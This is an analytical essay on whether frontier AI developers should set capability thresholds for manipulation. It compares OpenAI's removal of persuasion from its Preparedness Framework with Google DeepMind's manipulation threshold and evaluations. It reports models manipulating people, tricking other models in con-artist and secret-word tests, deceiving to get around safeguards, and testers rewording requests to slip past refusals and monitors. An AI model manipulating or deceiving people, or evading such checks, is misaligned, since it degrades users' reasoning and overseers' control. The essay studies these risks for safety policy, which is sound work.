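# Capability Thresholds for AI Manipulation and Safeguards Prepared in Advance

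## What manipulation is and how a capability threshold works

An artificial intelligence (AI) system manipulates a person when it changes what they believe or do by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. Advertisers and swindlers did this long before computers existed, but a chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply and keep a conversation going for weeks. People review only a small fraction of what chatbots write.

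The companies that build the most capable AI models typically manage severe risks with a frontier safety policy, a published protocol for keeping a model's risks at an acceptable level. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. Many of these policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. The usual examples are help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks. Developers and regulators disagree about whether policies should also set a threshold for the ability to manipulate people, and about whether safeguards can wait until a test finds a dangerous level of that ability.

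### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Much of the vocabulary comes from a group based largely at Google DeepMind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines "persuasion" as any influence on beliefs or actions that a person can, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is the kind of manipulation that plants a false belief. Coercion is not persuasion, because it relies on threats or incentives that the person cannot realistically resist.

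Suppose a chatbot has been told to get a man to move his pension into a new fund. Showing him the fees of both funds would be rational persuasion. Falsely telling him that the offer closes tonight would be deception. Telling him that a responsible father would have switched years ago would be manipulation without deception, because it works on his guilt and need not give him any false belief. Locking him out of his savings until he agrees would be coercion.

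*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps this scheme and adds a useful test. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it, whereas manipulation works by preventing or impairing that examination. The paper describes coercion as forcibly narrowing the person's choices.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and raises difficulties for all of them. Most people would count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation even though they are hard to miss, which is a problem for the popular idea that manipulation must be hidden. El-Sayed and colleagues leave secrecy out of their formal definition, which seems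 right for chatbots because a user may notice a guilt trip and give in anyway.

### A true number chosen to frighten

The definitions are harder to apply when a message is both true and frightening. For example, a chatbot might be instructed to talk a woman out of taking a medicine. It tells her, correctly, that the medicine doubles the risk of a blood clot, but not that the risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. She gets frightened and stops taking it.

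*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that gives people facts for a health decision with one that uses fear to push them into a bad decision. This chatbot does both in a single sentence. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of persuasion, because leaving out relevant information draws attention away from facts that may matter more. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as stirring up excessive negative emotion by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones. The chatbot's number is not exaggerated, but it leaves an exaggerated impression of the danger.

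The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the trickery account in which an emotion is faulty when it does not fit the situation, and attention is faulty when it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. The medicine case counts as manipulation because the woman's danger is too small to fit her fear, which the missing figures would probably dispel. Had the risk gone from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10, the same sentence would have come much closer to rational persuasion. Graphic warnings about smoking also frighten people, often without telling them anything new, but they are not obviously manipulative, because smoking is dangerous enough to warrant the fear.

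Manipulative messages are hard to count because whether a message is manipulative can depend on facts that appear nowhere in the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to label manipulative tactics in transcripts. Its accuracy was 95% on clear examples, but fell to 57% when checked against human labels on a set with many borderline cases. On a small sample of those cases, experts and laypeople agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. Counts of manipulative tactics are therefore reasonably reliable for blatant cases but less so for borderline ones.

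### Two kinds of harm and two kinds of measurement

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm, and each can occur without the other. Influence does process harm when it bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, whatever the result. It does outcome harm when it leaves that person or somebody else worse off. A fitness coach who shames a client into exercising does process harm even if the client ends up healthier. El-Sayed and colleagues give an example of outcome harm without process harm, in which an AI system uses honest argument to persuade someone to eat better and the person then develops an eating disorder.

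Laws and company policies mostly focus on outcomes. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, prohibits certain manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Researchers cannot ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers to measure it, so Akbulut and colleagues use a stand-in for each kind of harm.

They use *propensity*, or how often a model tries to manipulate people whether or not it succeeds, as a stand-in for process harm. They measure it as the share of the model's responses that contain at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as false urgency, appeals to guilt and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. Their stand-in for outcome harm is *efficacy*, or how much the model changes people's beliefs or actions compared with a control group that did not talk to it.

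How often a model uses manipulative tactics does not reliably predict how effectively it changes minds, so counting tactics cannot replace far more expensive studies with thousands of participants. Explicit instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of responses with such tactics, often without changing more minds. When a participant changes her mind after a conversation that mixed good arguments with scare tactics, the efficacy measurement does not show which of them moved her, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy. A large effect shows that a model can change minds, but showing that it did so by manipulation requires separate evidence.

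### How studies report effects

Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot that asks for a donation, while a control group of 100 reads a leaflet. In the chatbot group, 30 people donate, compared with 20 in the control group. The simplest way to report this is as a difference of 10 percentage points.

Many studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an action are the number of people who take it divided by the number who do not:

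- Leaflet: 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25
- Chatbot: 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.43
- Odds ratio: 0.43 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.7

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Here, a ratio of 1.7 means that 1.5 times as many people donated, not 1.7 times. The ratio alone is not enough to tell how common donating was to begin with. If only 1% of the readers had donated, the same ratio would mean a rise to about 1.7%, less than one percentage point. The same difference in percentage points can also produce different odds ratios. In an investment task run by Akbulut and colleagues, 52% of the control group staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, against 62% of those who had talked to a model instructed to manipulate. The difference is again about ten points, but the odds ratio is 1.52.

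Opinion studies often use percentage points in another sense. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers report the average shift. An average shift of 10 points may mean that everyone's rating changed a little or that a few people's ratings changed a lot.

The control group matters as much as the unit. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group one-sided information cards, so their figures measure what a conversation adds to slanted reading. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group chat with a model about a neutral topic, so their figures measure the whole effect of being argued with. The two sets of figures are therefore not directly comparable.

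Finally, a null result means that a test found no statistically reliable effect, which is weaker than showing that there is no effect. When Akbulut and colleagues asked people to donate to a political cause, 12% of the control group agreed, compared with 15% of those who had talked to the manipulative model. The odds ratio was 1.25, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.99 to 1.58. The result is null because that range just includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the range also includes effects large enough to matter to a political campaign.

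### Thresholds, alerts and buffers

A developer sets a capability threshold by working backwards from the harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes identifying the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then finding the smallest set of abilities a model would need to take one of them. Google calls the result a Critical Capability Level, and it has one for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory.

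A hypothetical developer worries that criminals will use its model to empty people's savings accounts. After studying how such fraud works, it concludes that the danger becomes severe once the model can talk 40% of test participants into sending play money to a stranger, so it sets its capability threshold there. The developer tests its models every six months, and scores have been rising by about 6 points between rounds. A model just under 40% could therefore be followed by one well over it before the next round. To warn itself that the capability threshold may be reached before then, the developer also sets an alert threshold at 30%. The 10-point gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer.

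A model that scores 24% does not trigger an alert. If the next one scores 31%, it crosses the alert threshold but stays below the danger level, and the developer runs closer tests and prepares its safeguards. But if progress sped up to 15 points a round, a model could score 28% without triggering the alert, and its successor would score 43%, above both the alert threshold and the danger level. The buffer between the two therefore depends on the developer's forecast of how fast models will improve. Google reserves the option of testing more often, or moving the alert threshold, if progress is too fast for the buffer.

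Real thresholds are less precise. Google describes its levels in words, and its alert thresholds may draw on expert judgement as well as test results. Any score also depends on elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do through instructions, further training or tools. If testers make little effort, a strong model can score about the same as a weak model that was tested carefully.

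### Why ability and not harm already done

The most obvious reason not to wait for evidence of actual harm is timing. Developers can test a model's ability to manipulate before release, but harm shows up afterward, when millions of people may already be using the model. If the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) have leaked or gone public, other people can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

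A clean record is also hard to interpret. The model may be unable to do harm, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody with bad intentions may have tried yet. A model's abilities are more direct evidence of the harm it could do, because a model that lacks the abilities a harmful scenario requires should not be able to contribute much to it. Google does use past incidents, but to judge how strong the safeguards must be once a model has reached a threshold.

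This reasoning assumes that harm stays small below some level of ability. That is fairly plausible for biological weapons, since a recipe that fails at a crucial step yields no weapon, but it may not hold for influence. Akbulut and colleagues point out that slight harm to individuals may add up to large harm to a society, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. A weak persuader with an enormous audience could therefore do damage that would be missed by any threshold based on persuasion in a single conversation.

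### What models can and cannot do in late 2026

The statement that current models "fail" at manipulation means only that no test has shown a model that can manipulate people systematically, in high-stakes matters, with severe results. Current models can persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that in text conversations, AI systems shifted opinions more than elite debaters did, and that an AI increased charitable giving, relative to a control group, by over three times as much as professional fundraisers did. This advantage has limits. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, it only matched coached debaters, and its average effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Covert attempts to shift opinion have had small effects.

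There are three views on what to do in the meantime. Some people think manipulation needs no capability threshold. Others think developers should define a threshold, watch for early warnings and apply safeguards as models approach it, as in Google's framework. A third group wants safeguards designed and tested before anyone has observed the ability, arguing that a warning may come too late or not at all.

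## The view that manipulation needs no capability threshold

OpenAI is the best-known holder of this view, but from December 2023 to April 2025 it tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks, tested its models for persuasive ability, and had a rule against releasing a model that scored too high. It then dropped the category and now relies on usage rules and monitoring after release to act against manipulation.

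### Persuasion as a tracked risk

OpenAI (2023) named four risks in the first version of its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. Strong persuasion is rare among humans because it takes a lot of work, such as a one-to-one conversation on a doorstep or a highly polished podcast. OpenAI worried mostly that a model could produce persuasion up to its own level of skill with almost no effort, so it graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could make that easy.

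| Level | What the model's content can match | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Typical human persuasion, such as an op-ed in a reputable paper or a chat with a randomly chosen person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
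| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | No human equivalent: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could keep developing it only if it rated High or lower. A High rating for persuasion would therefore have blocked a launch. But OpenAI never explained in the framework who would count as a country-wide change agent. Presumably it meant someone like the leader of a mass movement, who is far more persuasive than the author of a typical op-ed. OpenAI called the levels speculative.

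### How the models of 2024 and early 2025 scored

OpenAI published its results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. For GPT-4o, in August 2024, it compared how far political texts written by the model and by humans shifted participants' opinions. The model's texts were no more persuasive overall, though they were more persuasive in 3 of 12 comparisons. OpenAI placed the model just inside Medium.

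The system cards for o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5, published between December 2024 and February 2025, relied on other tests:

- **ChangeMyView.** On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI had models write replies, and human raters compared them with replies that forum members had written. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, came in at the 38th percentile. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all landed between roughly the 80th and 90th. OpenAI reserved the word "superhuman" for scores above the 95th.
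- **MakeMePay.** One model plays a con artist and tries to get money out of a second model, whose instructions give it $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, often by asking for just two or three dollars.
- **MakeMeSay.** One model tries to get a second model to say a secret word without catching on. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time.

OpenAI rated all of these models Medium. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they help explain why someone might abandon the threshold. Raters in the ChangeMyView test judged how persuasive a reply was, not whether it changed anyone's mind. In the other two tests, the target was a language model. Even if a model had scored perfectly on all three, OpenAI would have had little idea whether it could sway a country, which was the ability that would have blocked its release.

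### The five criteria and the removal

The second version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out on 15 April 2025. Under it the company tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the ability closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
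- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail. The same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, so the most natural reading is that they fail on severity. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety documents at length, concluded in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) that the only technical explanation he could find was the fifth criterion. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who defended the removal anonymously in Goldman and Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), gave a third possible explanation. He said that persuasion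 is hard to evaluate before release, and is more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a biological attack.

Persuasion arguably meets two of the criteria. OpenAI had described a plausible path to harm in 2023, and one-to-one persuasion at almost no cost was not available in 2021. Severity is harder to judge, largely because it is measured in deaths and dollars. A manipulated election need not kill anybody, and there is no agreed way to put a dollar value on it. Fraud losses can be counted in dollars, but they come in small amounts, so 200 million people would have to lose $1,000 each for the total to reach $200 billion. Some of the harm can also be undone, which matters for the fifth criterion. A voter can change her mind back and a bank can sometimes refund a victim, but nobody can reverse thousands of deaths.

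OpenAI seems to have decided that persuasion was the wrong kind of risk for its 2025 framework, and not just one that needed better tests. The framework introduced Research Categories for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria, in some cases because nobody can rigorously measure them. OpenAI included nuclear weapons and the ability of a model to copy itself and survive without human help, but left persuasion out.

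The part of the old category that OpenAI dropped was mostly persuasion of the public, and it kept some other parts under new names. In 2023, it had counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) as part of persuasion. The 2025 Research Categories include social engineering when a model needs it to complete a long attack on its own, and deception when a model uses it to get around its safeguards.

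### What OpenAI does instead

OpenAI named three replacements in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The first is the Model Spec, its published rules for its models' behavior, which prohibit using the models to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates misuse, including influence operations (coordinated, usually covert campaigns to sway public opinion).

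OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It cited as examples its work with C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where media came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

A good argument for this choice of tools is that the harm in a persuasive message depends heavily on who sends it, to whom, and how many times. Suppose a model writes a stirring paragraph against a new power line. A resident might read it out at a town meeting, or a foreign agency might post ten thousand variations of it under invented names. Someone testing the model before release sees only the paragraph and cannot tell these cases apart, but someone investigating accounts after release often can.

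The ability also has good uses that a developer would want to keep. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. It would be hard to reduce a model's ability to persuade people of false beliefs without also reducing its ability to correct such beliefs.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* describes a threat report from June 2026 about China-linked accounts that used ChatGPT to stir up American hostility to data centres and tariffs. OpenAI banned the accounts, and PC Gamer judged that the operation had achieved "basically nothing". This is encouraging but limited evidence that monitoring works, since investigators can report only the operations they catch and might miss a subtle campaign that succeeded. A developer can also monitor use only when it runs the model itself. Once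 a model's weights are public, nobody can watch how people use it.

### The frameworks in force in late 2026

OpenAI has not brought the category back. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the same three tracked categories as the 2025 framework: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rated both versions of the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training.

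Manipulation has reappeared in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. The framework explains how the company meets its obligations under a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers harmful manipulation. It defines the risk as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

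The new document's section on manipulation is a single paragraph, in which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and repeats its belief that monitoring after release may work better than evaluating models beforehand. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and sets out three tiers of ability for each, but does neither for manipulation.

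A high bar for severity cannot fully explain why OpenAI set no levels for manipulation in this document. The document's bar is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, since the risks it covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI appears to doubt that grading models by persuasive ability is useful, at least with existing tests.

Anthropic does not appear to have a manipulation threshold either. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. The 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework, acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but judged the ability too poorly understood to include in the company's commitments. This is a weaker claim than OpenAI's because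 better research could resolve the uncertainty.

### The evidence that influence is limited

Research on persuasion gives this view its best empirical support, though OpenAI did not appeal to it when it removed the category. If even well-funded professionals can barely persuade the public, a model that matches them may not be very dangerous.

The psychological part of the argument comes from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) he argues that people are much less gullible than popular accounts suggest, because they compare a message with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and what he or she stands to gain. Mercier reviews propaganda, advertising and political campaigns and finds that they mostly fail when they contradict what the audience already thinks, and that demagogues who seem to have converted a crowd have often just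 said what it wanted to hear.

Field experiments on election campaigns support the same conclusion. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 40 existing field experiments with 9 of their own, covering contact such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the effect on which candidate Americans chose in a general election was zero, in both the old experiments and the new ones. They found effects in two unusual situations: when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding persuadable voters, and when a campaign contacted voters long before election day and measured the result immediately. The effects of early contact faded.

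Advertising is slightly more persuasive. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential race on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement shifted a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect was similarly small regardless of who made or watched the advertisement.

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay apply this line of thought to AI in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that predictions of AI-driven chaos in the 2024 elections were overblown, partly because a message has no effect on people who never see it. Generative AI makes content cheaper to produce, but the supply of misleading content was never the main limit on its influence. People have limited attention and give most of it to sources they already know.

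The number of votes a chatbot can change depends on how many people give it their attention. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a conversation with a campaign's chatbot changes the vote of 5 in every 100 people who finish it, which would be an enormous effect by the standards of the field. If only 2 in every 100 voters have the conversation, it changes one vote in a thousand. In an electorate of 10 million, that is 10,000 votes, provided the effect lasts until polling day and the other side does nothing. That would be enough to decide only a very close race.

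This evidence is good, but it is too narrow to support the conclusion. Kalla and Broockman studied general elections, where most voters have a party and hear from both sides. But in a Miami experiment on a less partisan subject, published in 2016, the same two researchers found that a single doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The argument from attention is also weaker for chatbots than for leaflets, because a campaign has to interrupt people to reach them, whereas people open a chatbot by choice and often ask it for advice.

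Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's persuasive effect faded sharply, which suggests that AI persuasion has some of the same weaknesses as human persuasion. But a scam can succeed even if the effect fades, because the victim only has to stay convinced until the money is transferred.

Most importantly, the campaign studies bear on OpenAI's old High level much more than on its Critical level. They give good reason to doubt that a model could swing a whole country through persuasive messages alone, but they have little bearing on whether a model could spend six weeks befriending one official and talk her into handing over a password. Romance fraudsters already do something similar to ordinary people, and an average over thousands of voters would not reveal it.

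### Objections and replies

Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI that if society can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out of a framework for catastrophes. But he objected that OpenAI was considering only the mundane, reversible persuasion of the present. He did not see how society could cope with a model at the old Critical level, and he thought the whole purpose of a preparedness framework was to track risks long before they become problems. He added that a model might persuade people not to undo the harm.

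A defender of OpenAI can reply that the company reviews its categories periodically and can restore this one. Nobody has shown a model near the Critical level, and if Mercier is right about human vigilance, perhaps no model will reach it. A reassuring score on a bad test such as MakeMePay could also lead people to believe that OpenAI had ruled out a danger it had not measured. I find this a convincing case against the tests of 2025 but a poor reason for having no threshold, because a company that does not test for a jump in ability before release will probably learn of it from its users.

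Among the critics in Fortune, Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, was fairly neutral. He thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. He said it was unclear how this would work in politics, where AI's persuasive powers were "still a contested issue". That uncertainty makes any particular threshold hard to justify, as OpenAI's defenders would say, but it also makes it hard to be confident that the risk is small.

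Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and other research institutions, said that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be gravely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. This is a gap in the campaign research, which mostly reports averages for American voters. The best reply is that a threshold designed for catastrophes would not protect these people either. A chatbot that pressures one lonely teenager falls far below a threshold defined by thousands of deaths. Age limits, product design and consumer law are better suited to the problem.

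Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune that it would be troubling if companies dropped risks just as AI systems seemed to be "inching up" on them. ChangeMyView scores rose from the 38th percentile for the 2022 models to almost the 90th for the 2024 models, which fits her description. But the scores do not show that OpenAI was trying to avoid a High rating, because by early 2025 several successive models had scored in the same range and OpenAI had rated all of them Medium.

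The most developed criticism came a year later, in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026) by Andrew Maynard, a scholar of risk at Arizona State University. Maynard compared the safety and compliance documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. He found that the companies describe harmful manipulation fluently where the law requires it, but leave it out of most of the frameworks they design for themselves. He attributes this to four filters: whether a company can measure a risk, whether the harm is severe enough, whether anyone can audit it, and how far managing it would put the company at a disadvantage to its competitors. A risk that doesn't pass these filters becomes an "orphan", with nobody clearly responsible for it.

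Maynard regards OpenAI's internal work on persuasion as real but discretionary, because after April 2025 the company published no thresholds, promised no responses in advance, and kept no public record of how its thinking changed from one version to the next. He also sees little evidence that the risk suddenly grew before manipulation returned in the Frontier Governance Framework. He attributes its return to regulators, who had begun to influence the list of risks.

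OpenAI's defenders could use that last observation in the company's favor. If the danger had not grown, then the category came back to satisfy a legal requirement, and its section is nearly empty because the company had to write about a risk it does not think it can grade. They could add that OpenAI's reports on influence operations are public, and that a company can make someone responsible for a risk without setting a threshold for it. This fairly answers the charge that nobody at OpenAI is responsible for manipulation, but it does not address the lack of any promised response. If OpenAI's next model were twice as persuasive as GPT-6.2, an outsider could not tell from either framework whether the company would delay its release.

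## The view that safeguards should follow a threshold with early warning

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a manipulation threshold to its frontier safety policy. The threshold lets the company delay the more burdensome safeguards until a model is close to a dangerous level of ability.

Waiting to apply safeguards against manipulation makes sense because they can also restrict legitimate uses. A filter strict enough to stop a skilled con artist would probably also hinder a charity writing an appeal, or a nurse looking for words that might persuade a frightened patient to get vaccinated. A developer who waits for evidence spares these people a restriction that may turn out to be unnecessary. But the developer then has to notice the danger in time, and so relies heavily on the warning system.

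The fullest example is the *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google last revised in April 2026 as version 3.1. It sets out steps that start with imagining how a model could do severe harm and end with deciding whether to release the model.

### From threat model to threshold

The first step is threat modelling: working out who might misuse a model, how they would do it and how much damage would follow. For cyberattacks this is fairly concrete. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says staff studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, broke each one into stages, and asked specialists what each stage had cost and how far AI might reduce that cost.

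Manipulation has no comparable record to study. Google DeepMind started from El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between process harm and outcome harm. It kept only outcome harm because the framework is about abilities that lead to severe damage. It then concentrated on the high-risk areas that its experts judged "least remote". It did not name these areas in the report or estimate how much harm a manipulative model could do in them.

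This work produced a single Critical Capability Level, "harmful manipulation level 1". Version 3.1 also has a lower tier, called a Tracked Capability Level, meant to catch harm that is significant but not severe. That tier covers weapons and models that might escape human control, but not manipulation. A model that helped criminals ruin a few hundred families could therefore stay below every level in the framework, although Google's other safety rules would still apply to it.

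### What the wording covers

In plain terms, a model reaches the level if it can manipulate people well enough to change what they think and do in important matters, and severe harm could reasonably result. Each clause of Google's definition narrows this.

- "Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior." Fooling one gullible user is not enough, and neither is changing opinions alone. If a woman tells a survey that she no longer trusts her bank but leaves her savings there, the model has changed a belief and no behavior.
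- "In identified high stakes contexts." Somebody has to identify the context. A model that is brilliant at selling shoes does not qualify. Read strictly, nor does a model that turns out to be dangerous in a setting that nobody has thought of yet.
- "Over the course of interactions with the model." The victim has to be talking to the model. A fake online friend would count, but a model that only writes posts for a covert campaign seems to fall outside the definition. Cheap mass-produced content of that sort was a large part of what worried OpenAI in 2023.
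- "Reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale." Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss counts as $1 billion. "Additional" means in comparison with a world that has no generative AI. Google does not put a figure on "severe", whereas OpenAI's framework has one in deaths and dollars.

The last clause means that no experiment can settle the matter alone. Researchers can measure how many volunteers sign a petition after talking to a chatbot, but someone then has to judge whether a model with that effect could also swing an election or start a run on a bank. Google has not published a method for making that judgment.

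### Tests, alerts and the response plan

Google assesses a new frontier model against its thresholds before first releasing it outside the company, though it may give a few trusted testers access earlier. It then checks after each round of post-training (the later training that shapes how a model behaves) whether the model's abilities have grown enough to warrant another full assessment.

Google calls its central tests early warning evaluations. Testers try to give the model whatever help a real attacker might add, then compare its results with the alert threshold. If the model crosses that threshold, experts work out how close it is to the danger level, and the company draws up a response plan.

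Most response plans centre on safeguards. But if Google concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the danger level, the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has proved too easy, but it also lets the company respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it, and outsiders have to trust its reasons.

The history of the weapons threshold shows how much depends on such judgements. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. Google then revised the framework to give more weight to real-world harm, and under the new version a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not cross the alert threshold. Google DeepMind kept its safeguards in place anyway.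 The revision may well have been an improvement, but without that caution, a change of method would have cancelled a warning that was still in effect.

### The safety case and the decision to release

Under the framework, a model that has not reached any of the levels counts as an acceptable risk, and Google can release it without further safeguards. If a model has reached a level, staff assemble safeguards, which might include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring conversations, closing accounts and verifying users. Testers then try to get around these safeguards.

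The staff also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. For manipulation, they might argue that the model refuses most requests to pressure a victim, and that when testers reworded requests to get round the refusals, monitors caught nearly all of the conversations within a day. They might add that few people have attempted this kind of fraud so far, so the expected harm is small. A reviewer can challenge any step of this argument, for instance by asking what happens if a victim sends the money within an hour.

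A governance body inside Google reads the safety case and decides whether to release the model. The decision can be reconsidered if incidents occur after release. For misuse risks, including manipulation, only external releases need this approval. Google considers its existing staff controls, such as background checks, sufficient to prevent internal misuse.

Google concedes that it "cannot always anticipate" which safeguards will suit models more advanced than today's, and that it may choose specific ones only when a model reaches a capability level. So for manipulation, the company has prepared a procedure but not necessarily the safeguards themselves. The procedure is useful because it settles who must approve a release and what evidence they need. But it is hard to build a monitor that can tell a patient fraudster from a supportive friend over several weeks of conversation. If nobody has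 started building one when the model reaches the level, the company will have to delay the release or use a cruder safeguard.

### Moderate security, and the reasons for it

Google deals with the theft of model weights separately, using a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. For manipulation it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is the second level plus protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. The extra measures may include background checks, an insider-threat team, and simulated attacks by skilled intruders. Google recommends the same level for weapons and cyberattacks, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate its own AI research.

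Google thinks very tight security against manipulation isn't worth the lost innovation, because the harm unfolds relatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. For example, banks can delay suspicious transfers, and journalists can expose a covert campaign while it is still running.

OpenAI may have dropped persuasion as a category partly because such harm is neither immediate nor impossible to remedy. Google kept the category but asked for less protection, which seems the better response, since a slow harm can still be severe. But slowness helps only if somebody notices the harm and can stop it. The case for less protection is strongest for mass campaigns, which many people can see. Social defences are much weaker when a model spends weeks trying to manipulate one official in private.

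### How Google applied the framework to Gemini

Google DeepMind published its first determination on manipulation in November 2025, for Gemini 3 Pro. It recruited 610 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Of these, 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. The other 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of an assigned position and given a list of optional manipulative techniques. The researchers recorded each person's opinion before and after, and measured behavior by whether participants would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

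Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the previous model. Google DeepMind reported that the results did not come near the alert threshold. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had some ability to influence people but had not reached the Critical Capability Level.

Google DeepMind also counted how often the model used manipulative techniques. The newer model used them more often than the older one, both when instructed to persuade and when instructed only to help a simulated user make a decision. The company found no sign that this made the model more effective and promised to keep monitoring it. Because the threshold concerns what a model can achieve, the company based its decision mainly on efficacy. The increase did not count against release and had no other formal consequence. That follows from the framework's logic, but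 an ordinary user who asks for help with a decision might reasonably care more about how often the model uses manipulative techniques than about whether it reaches the threshold.

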